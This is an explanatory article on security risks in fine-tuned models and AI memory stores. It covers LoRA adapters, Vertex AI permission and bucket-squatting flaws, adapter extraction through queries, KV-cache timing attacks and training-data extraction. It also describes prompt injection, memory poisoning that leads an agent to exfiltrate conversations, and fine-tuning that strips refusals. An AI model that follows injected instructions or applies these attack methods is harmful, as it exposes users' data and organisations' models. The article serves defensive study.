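# Security of Fine-Tuning and Persistent Memory in Foundation Models

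## Two ways to customise a foundation model

A foundation model, or base model, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people adapt to many uses. They do this in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Persistent memory leaves the model unchanged and stores information from one session for use in later ones. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts. A lawyer at the firm might then tell the assistant that she wants her summaries in French, and the assistant would store that preference for later sessions.

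Fine-tuning and persistent memory both bring in data that the original developer never saw, and both give more people a way to change how the system behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, points out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. There may therefore be no single party that knows everything that went into the product. Security researchers study how an attacker can steal what a fine-tuned model or memory holds, plant something false in it or make it leak, and how well the known protections work.

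### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program combines with the input text. The program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights a little to make that token more likely. After enough repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned, though nobody can look up a given fact in them. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes. Ordinary use, including conversation, does not change the weights.

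Supervised fine-tuning resumes training with pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For a summarising tool, the input is an article and the output is a good summary of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the desired output and $\Phi$ the full set of weights. The inner term is the (log) probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired output, given the input and the part of the output that comes before. The training program adds this up over every token of every pair and adjusts the weights to raise the total. The formula has no term for whether an example is true, or for who supplied it. A false pair pulls on the weights in the same way as a correct one.

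Developers train from preferences or rewards when a quality is easier to judge than to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide describes direct preference optimisation, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training moves the model towards the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the high scores. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that this only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, because a success rate of 0% leaves nothing to strengthen. The choice of method also changes what an attacker would need to corrupt, since a mislabelled comparison or a faulty grader can teach the model the wrong behaviour, as a bad example can in supervised training.

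An organisation that has the base weights can fine-tune the model on its own machines. Otherwise, it can use a fine-tuning service, which trains the provider's model on data the customer uploads. However, OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customised version is a new model as large as the old one. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For each matrix $W$ that the developer wants to adapt, LoRA computes

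$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are. The constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect, and dividing it by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when a developer changes the rank.

For example, a square matrix $W$ of width 4,096 holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the pair holds 131,072, or 0.78% as many as $W$. $A$ reduces 4,096 incoming values to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096 before the model adds them to the output of $W$. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 combinations of the incoming values, however long the training runs. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs few such combinations, and on GPT-3 they found that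 a rank of one or two could be enough where the full matrix had a rank of 12,288.

Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first update. On GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file a developer stores for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

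A small adapter file can have a large effect on a model. Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million extra numbers on RoBERTa large, a language model with 355 million weights, and reached an average score of 89.0 on a standard set of language tests, against a published 88.9 for full fine-tuning. This is one result, on a model that is old and tiny by current standards.

Developers can keep an adapter separate and swap it for another, or merge it by computing $W'$ once and storing the result. *LoRA* recommends merging for speed, because the merged model needs no extra calculation, and *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, still presents the method this way, though it omits the factor $\alpha/r$. Merging also matters for security because $W'$ has the same shape as $W$, so someone who receives only the merged model sees one ordinary matrix with no visible sign of the merge. Recovering the base weights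 by subtracting the adapter requires a copy of the adapter.

### Persistent memory

A model works only with the text in its context window, which by default starts empty in each new session. Memory software fills part of that window with text from earlier sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. The entries can be facts about the user or the surroundings, records of how past tasks went, or procedures that an agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks with tools) can load and follow. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most valuable target for attackers, because an agent executes them directly.

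Commercial products and research systems use several kinds of memory store. The simplest holds saved notes, which are short statements such as a name or a dietary preference. ChatGPT keeps these notes separate from the conversations they came from, and saves them either at the user's request or unprompted.

Searchable chat history lets the software search past conversations for relevant details when this seems likely to improve a reply, rather than rely on a fixed list. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user's earlier mention of liking Thai food may affect a later answer about lunch. The details drawn from history change as the software updates which ones it treats as useful, so a user who wants something kept permanently has to save it as a note.

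A vector database suits larger collections, such as a company's manuals or thousands of records of past tasks. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. For each question, the software computes an embedding, finds the nearest passages and copies their text into the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as one case of retrieval-augmented generation, which means pairing a model with a searchable knowledge base. This approach lets an organisation update the information the system uses without retraining.

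Coding agents often rely on plain files that they read at start-up. Anthropic documents two kinds for Claude Code, its programming agent. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for a project, a user or a whole organisation. The agent writes the other kind, called auto memory, from the corrections and preferences it encounters as it works. Both enter the model's input as context, not as enforced settings, so the model may fail to follow them.

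An example from Anthropic shows how a conversation can affect later behaviour. A developer tells Claude Code to "always use pnpm, not npm" (two rival programs for installing JavaScript packages). The agent saves this in a memory folder on the developer's machine, with a label for the kind of note and, in files with a standard header, the time of writing. An index file in the same folder lists what is stored where. When the developer opens a new session the next day, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The agent opens the longer files only when it needs them. When the developer asks for a new package, the model's input contains both the request and the index line about the note. If that line states the preference, the model is likely to choose pnpm. If it only points to another file, the preference reaches the model's input only if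 the agent opens that file.

None of this changes the model's weights or affects its other users. To get the same result through fine-tuning, the developer's company would have collected a few hundred requests, with pnpm commands as the desired answers, and trained the model on them. The preference would then apply to everyone who used the resulting model, and no one could find it by reading a file.

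### Who can change each layer, and how to undo it

More people can write to a layer than one might expect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four points of access for fine-tuning: the training data, the weights, adapters shared for download, and the upload interface of a hosted service. It is less obvious who can write to memory. Besides the user, the model can save something it infers is worth keeping, and the text behind that inference may come from a web page or an email.

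| Layer | What it stores | Who can write to it | Can a person read it? | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned weights | A complete set of altered weights | Suppliers of training data; whoever runs the training or can edit the file | No, only the training data | Go back to an earlier copy, or retrain without the bad data |
| LoRA adapter | Matrices $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix | The same people, plus anyone who publishes an adapter that others install | No, only the training data | Remove the adapter, or subtract it if merged; retrain to keep the good part |
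| Saved notes | Short statements about the user | The user; the assistant | Yes | Delete the note and its sources |
| Chat history | Past conversations and details drawn from them | The user; the assistant; authors of any text that enters a chat | The chats, yes; the derived details, in part | Delete the chat and any separate note made from it |
| Vector database | Passages and their embeddings | Anyone who can add documents; an agent with write access | The passages, yes; the embeddings, no | Delete the passage and its embedding |
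| Start-up files | Instructions and notes in plain text | The user, colleagues who share the project, administrators, the agent | Yes | Edit or delete the file |

The largest difference, which is not clear from the last column, is how hard it is to remove a single harmful item. A memory entry is stored separately, so deleting it keeps it out of later inputs. A training record can't be deleted from the model this way because it changed many weights slightly, and later records changed the same weights again by amounts that depended on the earlier changes. Removing a whole adapter is easy, but it also discards the useful training.

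Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove one record's influence from a model while keeping the rest of what it learned. Vassilev and colleagues divide the techniques into exact ones, which retrain the model from scratch or from a saved intermediate state, and approximate ones, which adjust the existing weights to counteract the record. Exact unlearning gives the stronger guarantee but takes more computing. It may be practical for a small adapter if the organisation still has the training data and knows which record to leave out. Identifying that record depends on provenance, meaning a log of where data, weights or memory entries came from and who changed them.

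Deleting a memory is simpler but can take several steps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a saved note and the chat that produced it must be deleted separately. A user who wants the information gone also has to remove any copy in uploaded files, the memory summary or connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option only reduces future references to the information, without deleting it at the source. The memory summary that ChatGPT shows its users may also leave out details that the software can still use.

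Remembered information can also become training data. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. For business and education workspaces, training on customers' content is off by default. Once a remembered detail has been used in training, it is like any other training record, and deleting the saved note does not undo the training.

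### Injection, poisoning and two kinds of loss

Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to recommend a certain product. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data together, as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. They call the hidden-content version indirect prompt injection and also recognise a direct version, in which the user types text that overrides the application developer's instructions.

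Poisoning means planting false or malicious content in training data or in memory. The NIST taxonomy uses the word only for attacks during training, whether on the data or on the model itself, while Dash and colleagues and others who study agents also apply it to memory. The wider use makes sense because in both cases the attacker acts once and the effect lasts, which is what makes poisoning dangerous. An injected instruction works only when it is in the model's input. However, an attacker can use injection to poison memory, when hidden text induces an agent to save a false entry that later sessions retrieve.

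Attacks also differ in the damage they do. A loss of confidentiality occurs when someone accesses or discloses sensitive information without authorisation, for example by copying a company's adapter, reconstructing a training record from a model's answers or reading a stranger's saved notes. The assistant may go on working perfectly after such an attack. A loss of integrity occurs when an attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker. A poisoned dataset can do this without revealing any information. The distinction matters in practice because encryption can stop a thief from reading a memory store but does not protect against a false note that the assistant wrote there with valid permission. A single attack can cause both losses, for example when a false entry leads an agent to send later conversations to an outside address.

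Vassilev and colleagues add a separate category, misuse enablement, for attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on a model. Fine-tuning can do this by training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The attacker may be a paying customer with permission to upload training data.

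## Where fine-tuning data and custom weights are kept, and how they can be stolen

A company that uses a hosted fine-tuning service gives the provider its training data, which may include contracts, medical notes or customers' messages. Once training finishes, the provider also holds the custom weights. By then, both exist in several copies, and different people and programs can open each copy.

### One job from upload to deletion

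Suppose a law firm uploads 3,000 old contracts, each paired with a summary by one of its lawyers, and asks a service to train a LoRA adapter on them. Services differ in the details, but the job passes through roughly these stages.

| Stage | What the service holds | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The training file, usually in cloud storage | Staff with access to that storage; the service's own account |
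| Validation | The same file, opened so that software can check its format and contents | The service's own account |
| Training | Readable examples, the base weights and the changing custom weights | Any code that runs in the job; the provider's administrators |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the custom weights from partway through training | Anyone who can read the job's output storage |
| Model registry | The finished weights, with a name and version number | Staff and programs with permission to view, export or deploy models |
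| Deployment | Another copy of the weights, on a server that answers requests | The account that runs the server; anything else that can read its storage |
| Logs | Records of requests and errors, sometimes with prompts and answers | Administrators, support staff and monitoring tools |

A service account is an identity that a cloud platform gives to a program instead of a person. When a lawyer starts a fine-tuning job, a service account fetches the training file for her. She may have permission to open only one folder, while the service account can open every folder the firm has. Anyone who takes control of the service account gets that wider access.

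*ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces how a single job on Google's Vertex AI platform crosses several boundaries between the customer's part of the cloud and Google's. Tuning takes place in a project (a separate set of cloud resources) that Google runs for the customer, and the training code runs in another. The finished model then appears in the registry in the customer's project, and deployment copies it into a third project on Google's side. *ModeLeak* found that the storage there held every model the customer had deployed, including the adapters of its language models. The registry shows the customer only one entry for the model, so the other copies are easy to forget.

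Checkpoints are also easy to overlook. A service saves them so that training can resume after a crash, or so that the customer can go back to an earlier version if the last one has learned the examples too closely. Each checkpoint is a working model, so the second-to-last one may be as useful to a thief as the final one.

The provider's terms set how long each copy lasts, and the firm needs to check the retention period separately for the training file, checkpoints, finished weights and logs. Even after the firm deletes the training file, an attacker may be able to recover parts of the contracts from the weights. The provider may also still have a model's weights after customers lose access to it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defines a shutdown as the point at which a model is no longer accessible, which leaves open whether the company has erased the weights.

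### Which services still accept new jobs

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models will stop running on 23 October 2026.

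The closure affects security because it gives customers a reason to keep training files they might otherwise have deleted, and to upload them to a second company. OpenAI does not give customers the weights of its hosted models, so a customer who wants to move has to train a new model elsewhere from the original examples.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning those two models. Existing customers could continue training them until at least the end of September 2026, and the resulting models run until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, Microsoft ends training when the base model retires and keeps the customised versions running for another year.

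Google trains and serves custom models on Vertex AI, and Amazon has offered fine-tuning through its Bedrock platform since 2023. An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) does not have to wait for a provider to offer fine-tuning. It can rent machines from any provider and keep the adapter as a file, but it then has to protect that file itself.

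### Excessive cloud permissions

Vertex AI lets customers run their own code during training. When Unit 42 examined it for *ModeLeak*, the only permission a user needed for this was the one to create a custom job. The code ran under a service account that by default could read, write and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and open every table in BigQuery, Google's database service. A junior analyst who could start training jobs could therefore have read data that her own account could not open.

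*ModeLeak* also describes a second flaw, which required someone at the victim organisation to deploy a model that the attacker had tampered with, perhaps after downloading it from a public repository. Once running, the model gave the researchers control of a service account with read-only permission. That was enough to copy every model deployed in the project, along with the adapter files of its fine-tuned language models. Google's console had greyed out the export button for those language models, but the files themselves could still be copied.

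Google had fixed both flaws by November 2024, when The Hacker News (2024) covered the report. The researchers had attacked their own test project and copied models only from it. Unit 42 therefore showed that one weak point could expose everything a customer had deployed, but it did not show one customer reading another's adapters.

A later flaw let an outsider start an attack with no access to the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), also published by Unit 42, examined the Python library that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the developer didn't name a storage bucket, the library built a name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could register the name first and receive the victim's model. The attack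 worked only if the victim had not yet used the default bucket in that region.

At that point the attacker already has the weights. Hadad also replaced the upload with a malicious file in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Vertex AI collected it. When the victim deployed the model, the file ran the attacker's code and sent out the credentials of a service account on Google's side. With those credentials, Hadad could read the storage of other deployments in the test environment, including one complete model with its trained weights. The account also had access to the names of the victim's BigQuery tables and to server logs that contained the names of other active deployments.

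Unit 42 reported this flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added random characters to the bucket names on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0 of the library. Developers who still run 1.139.0 or 1.140.0, the two versions Hadad found vulnerable, need to upgrade.

In a separate investigation, Unit 42 reported that an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's entire Google Cloud environment. Google responded by clarifying how the platform uses accounts. According to the security blog Security Point Break (2026), Google now also recommends that customers replace the default service account with their own, with only the permissions it needs.

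Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security products, so its findings warrant some caution. Its several reports about one platform also reflect where its researchers looked more than how Google compares with its rivals. But Google's fixes confirm that the two *ModeLeak* flaws and the upload flaw were real.

Narrow permissions would have limited the damage from the custom-job flaw. If the service account for the law firm's job can open only the folder with the 3,000 contracts, code that takes over the account can get only those contracts. This helps less when the account belongs to the provider, as it did when Unit 42 copied the adapters, because the customer can't change its permissions. The customer can still control which models it deploys. Unit 42 advises organisations to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive models, to keep test projects separate from live projects,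 and to check every model before deploying it.

### Copying an adapter through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model's behavior without taking its files, by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training another model on the pairs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, call this functionality extraction. It requires only the access that any customer of the model has.

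Fine-tuned models give the attacker a head start, because the base model is often public and only the adapter is secret. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, write the attacker's goal as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{D}\big(F(x), F'(x)\big)$$

where $F$ is the victim's model, $F'$ is the copy and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart their answers to an input $x$ are. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over inputs of the kind the victim's model handles. The attacker adjusts only $\Delta\theta'$, the weights of the copy's own adapter, and gets everything else from a public base model.

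Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. They trained adapters of rank 4 on five collections of images and then attacked the resulting models. The attacker knew the names of the categories but had none of the training images. A language model wrote descriptions for each category, and an image generator made pictures from them. The attacker could then query the victim's model up to 10,000 times to see how it labelled the pictures, and used the labels to train a copy. To save queries, the main version of the attack asks only about pictures on which the copy is unsure or disagrees with the description. This version had the following results:

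| Images | Accuracy of victim's model | Accuracy of copy with the same base model | Accuracy of copy with a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Assorted objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

The paper's headline attack success rate, 96.60%, is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim model's accuracy on indoor scenes (82.61 / 85.52). When the attacker used a different base model from the victim's, the best result was 76.09%, although the abstract reads as though the higher figure held in that case too. Keeping the base model secret would therefore make the copy a good deal worse. This may be hard in practice, since many companies advertise which model they build on.

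The method also isn't always the best one available. An older attack that queries the victim with existing images did slightly better on food with the same base model, reaching 82.5% accuracy. With a different base model, it lost that advantage, and its accuracy on food fell to 14.5%.

The attacker ends up with different weights that behave similarly. These are enough to compete with the victim's product, but the attacker doesn't get the adapter file or the training images.

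It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to language models. A classifier chooses from a short list of categories, while the law firm's model can write any text, so 10,000 queries might cover only a small part of what it does. But each answer gives the attacker a whole passage to train on instead of a single label. Zhao and colleagues cite work that copied language models through their query interfaces and achieved competitive performance, but they consider it impractical to recover every weight in a model that has billions.

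Query limits are the obvious protection, but they mostly just delay an attacker. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, sending 10,000 takes ten days with one account and one day with ten. An honest business customer may also send 10,000 queries, so a provider has to look at their content as well as their number. Zhao and colleagues also list watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern into a model's answers. An owner who finds the pattern in a rival's model has evidence of copying, but only after the copy has been made. Wang and colleagues suggest deploying a varied set of adapters to confuse the attacker, a defence they describe as preliminary.

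### Timing leaks on shared servers

Providers save money by serving many customers from the same machines. With LoRA, they can load the base model once and apply a different adapter to each request. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs in Cloud* that sharing memory and caches this way can leak one customer's prompts to another.

Before a model responds, it processes the whole prompt and calculates intermediate values for each token, which the server stores in a key-value cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those values and start its answer sooner. This leaks information, because the delay before the first token shows whether someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

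For example, a lawyer might name two companies when asking an assistant to review their merger. A stranger who uses the same server could send the same opening words with different company names and time each reply. An unusually quick reply suggests that the stranger guessed the names correctly.

This attack is practical because the attacker can guess one piece at a time. Suppose a secret passage has five words and the attacker has 1,000 candidates for each. Guessing the whole passage at once could take $1{,}000^5$ attempts, or a million billion. If the attacker can use the cache to check each word in turn, 5,000 attempts are enough. Some servers match only blocks of several tokens, which makes each guess harder.

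Several groups have turned this into working attacks. *Mirage* (2026) describes EarlyBird, which recovers prompts from differences in delay, and PromptPeek, which tries out possible continuations of a prompt. It also cites an audit of commercial services, which found that an outsider can tell from timing alone when a server reuses a cached prompt.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the gap in response time between cached and new prompts grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, and also depends on the hardware. In some conditions, cached prompts took as long as new ones, which left an attacker nothing to measure. Other customers' traffic may also hide the gap. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports that an attack by an ordinary remote customer, who can only send requests and time the responses,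 became unreliable on a busy server. The experiments used prepared text and did not try to recover real users' prompts. Heavy traffic is an unreliable defence, because an attacker can come back when the server is quiet.

All of these attacks reveal prompts. A quick reply doesn't reveal an adapter's weights, and none of these studies recovered them.

Adapters do affect who is at risk. An adapter changes the intermediate values, so a server can't correctly reuse a cache entry made with one adapter for a request that uses another. If only the law firm's staff use its adapter, the people who could use timing to learn about one another's prompts mostly work at the firm. The risk is greater when a software company sells one fine-tuned assistant to hundreds of law firms, because they all use the same adapter and could share its cache.

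The simplest protection is tenant isolation, which here means giving each customer a separate cache. This removes the timing leak between customers but repeats work that a shared cache avoids. If 1,000 customers use an assistant that begins every conversation with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the model processes those instructions once with a shared cache but 1,000 times with separate caches, for a total of two million tokens. A compromise is to isolate only text that a classifier marks as sensitive. *Mirage* points out that everyone who sends marked text, including honest users, still loses the full benefit of sharing it. Separate caches also don't stop other leaks, such as token lengths that an eavesdropper can observe in encrypted network traffic.

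### Customer-held keys and confidential computing

Encryption protects a stored adapter from someone who copies the file but doesn't have the key. A customer who holds the key can also cut off the provider's access by withdrawing it. But the service has to decrypt the adapter to run it, so an attacker who controls a service account with permission to read the adapter may receive the decrypted file, no matter who holds the key.

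The problem is worse on a phone or laptop, where the user can inspect the memory. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting parts of the base model and its adapters on such devices and keeping the keys in protected hardware. The scheme is designed to resist attempts to reconstruct the weights, for example by further fine-tuning, but it has no formal cryptographic guarantee. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or leaks of the keys.

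Confidential computing tries to protect the adapter while it is in use. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the company that owns the hardware can't read it. The processor also signs a report of which software started in the virtual machine, so that a remote customer can check that software. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service built on TDX for three parties: the owner of a private adapter, a client with private text, and a cloud operator that neither wants to trust with their secrets.

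The adapter waits in storage in encrypted form, and the virtual machine starts from a fixed, read-only copy of the software. The owner and the client each connect to it separately and send a fresh random number. In return, each receives a signed report that contains the value

$$d = \mathrm{SHA512}\big(p, n, K, s, \rho, w, H(L)\big)$$

SHA512 and $H$ are hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The inputs are the protocol's identifier $p$, the random number $n$, the public key $K$ of the connection, the session $s$, the role $\rho$ (owner or client), the name $w$ of the software and the log $L$ of what the machine loaded at start-up. Each party calculates $d$ and compares it with the value in the report. An attacker who diverts the connection to another machine has a different $K$, and one who replays an old report has the wrong $n$, so the fingerprints differ.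 Each party also checks that the start-up log matches software it has approved. The owner sends the adapter's key, and the client sends its text, only after these checks pass.

In tests on real TDX hardware, the parties accepted the service in all three normal starts and rejected it in both starts where the program or its start-up settings had been altered. Neither the key nor the client's text left its owner in the rejected cases, even though the altered program still reported its old name.

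In another test, a base-model file was replaced after the software had checked it, much as Hadad replaced an upload before Vertex AI collected it. All 180 answers changed when the software reopened the file, but none changed when it used the copy already in memory.

The adapter in this study extracts hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations, and someone might want to steal one like it because it makes the model much more accurate. The protected service got every detail right in 60% of 400 test dialogues, compared with 14.25% for the base model without the adapter, even with three worked examples in each prompt. The model with the adapter produced identical text for all 400 dialogues with and without the surrounding protected service.

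The protected service reportedly took 0.94% longer than running the model directly, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. Both runs took place inside TDX, so this figure includes the connection and scheduling around the model but not any time TDX itself adds compared with an ordinary server. The extra time ranged from 2.22% for the shortest requests to 0.48% for the longest, because a fixed overhead is a smaller share of a longer run.

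A commercial provider would find the set-up restrictive. It runs one fixed adapter on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion weights, and handles one request at a time on an ordinary processor. The owner can supply only one key. Hosting companies save money by running many owners' adapters on one base model, but Li, Ma and Yan leave switching between adapters to future work. They also describe LoRATEE, a 2025 system that serves many private adapters and passes part of the calculation to a graphics processor, but its developers ran the protected part in simulation.

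The cloud platform also failed the paper's strict check, which requires the processor's security updates to be current, so the experiments used a relaxed version. An adapter's owner who rents similar machines would likewise have to either accept outdated protection or withhold the key. Even with current updates, the design does not protect against leaks through the processor's timing and caches, or against copying through queries. A client with legitimate access could still collect 10,000 of the service's answers and train a copy on them.

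## Recovering training records from a fine-tuned model

Someone who can only send questions to the law firm's assistant may still be able to recover parts of the 3,000 contracts in its training data. This is possible because of memorisation, in which a model retains specific training records and may reproduce them in its answers.

### Why fine-tuning data is easy to memorise

A model first learns what its training records have in common. Nearly all of the firm's contracts contain similar clauses on payment and termination, so thousands of examples adjust the weights in roughly the same direction. A client's bank account number may appear in only one contract, and nothing in the others helps predict it. Once the model has learned the clauses, further training can improve its predictions of the contracts mostly by memorizing details like that number.

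Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured this by splitting a dataset in half and training one model on each half. For each token $x_t$ of a record in the first half, they calculated

$$\mathrm{TRA}_t = \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_{\theta}$ is the probability from the model that trained on the record, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability from the other model. Both models learn the standard clauses, so these mostly cancel out. If the first model gives the next digit of an account number a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. The first model must have got most of that advantage from the record itself.

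The experiments used made-up job applications, medical cases with invented patient numbers, and student essays that contained real contact details. Models memorised more when the training set was small, because each record accounted for a larger share of the updates. They also memorised more at a higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments to the weights at each step. Extra passes through the data also increased memorisation, up to about ten times the number of passes that gave the best results on held-out records. Model size made no consistent difference if training stopped at that best number of passes.

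Developers often stop fine-tuning when the average result on held-out records stops improving, a practice known as early stopping. In experiments, it removed much of the memorisation but worked worst for rare details. In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 job applications. In 1 to 10% of them, the desired answer was the applicant's favourite number, four random digits that appeared nowhere in the application. The rarer these examples were, the more strongly the model memorised them. The ordinary applications kept improving the average result for several passes, so training continued and the model saw the favourite numbers again in each pass. When the researchers used only the favourite-number examples, early stopping ended training after one pass. A good average result on held-out records is therefore poor evidence of privacy.

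### Completing a record from its opening words

In prefix extraction, an attacker gives the model the text that comes before a secret and checks whether the model continues with the secret. The attacker has to know or guess the preceding text. For example, a former employee might have an old email with a phone number blacked out, or a stranger might know the wording of a standard form.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 general emails and 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text before the number and counted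 only exact matches of the digits.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested secrets repeated up to 50 times. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into 75,000 other training examples and fine-tuned the model for three passes through the data, also with LoRA. Their attacker knew the text before each secret and could see only the model's answers. The table shows the share of secrets recovered in each study.

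| Times in training data | Llama-3.2-1B (Enron) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B (Enron) | Llama-3.2-1B (hidden secrets) | Gemma-2-2B (hidden secrets) | Gemma-3-1B (hidden secrets) | VaultGemma-1B (hidden secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.6% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | – | – | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
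| 20 | – | – | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | – | – | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Repeating a record in the training data makes it easier to recover. Noor, Lyu and Jiang trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different repetition counts. The model revealed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 98% when each appeared fifty times.

It is harder to explain why the same Llama model revealed a third of the phone numbers that appeared once in one study's training data but none of the secrets that appeared once in the other's. The Enron training set was less than a quarter the size of the other set, which would increase memorisation. The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, so the base models may already have been trained on some of them. The main results include no recovery rate for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear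 how much any earlier training on the emails contributed.

Training settings can matter as much as repetition. In separate runs, Noor, Lyu and Jiang tuned the settings for each model's performance on its tasks. Gemma-3-1B then revealed 93.6% of the secrets that appeared ten times, compared with 1.1% in the table. A company therefore cannot treat any number of repetitions as safe. Both studies used models with at most 2.6 billion weights, and the rates may differ for the much larger models that commercial services offer.

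### Membership inference and false accusations

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the simplest test flags any record whose probability is above some threshold. A successful test can be a serious breach even if no text leaks. If a model's training data came from an addiction clinic, learning that someone's record was in it reveals that the person was a patient.

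An attacker can also use such a test to check guesses from prefix extraction. In the Enron study, the attacker could see each token's probability as well as the answer. Al Sahili and colleagues compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong phone number and found that the correct one had the higher probability about 91% of the time, and that more elaborate tests did little better.

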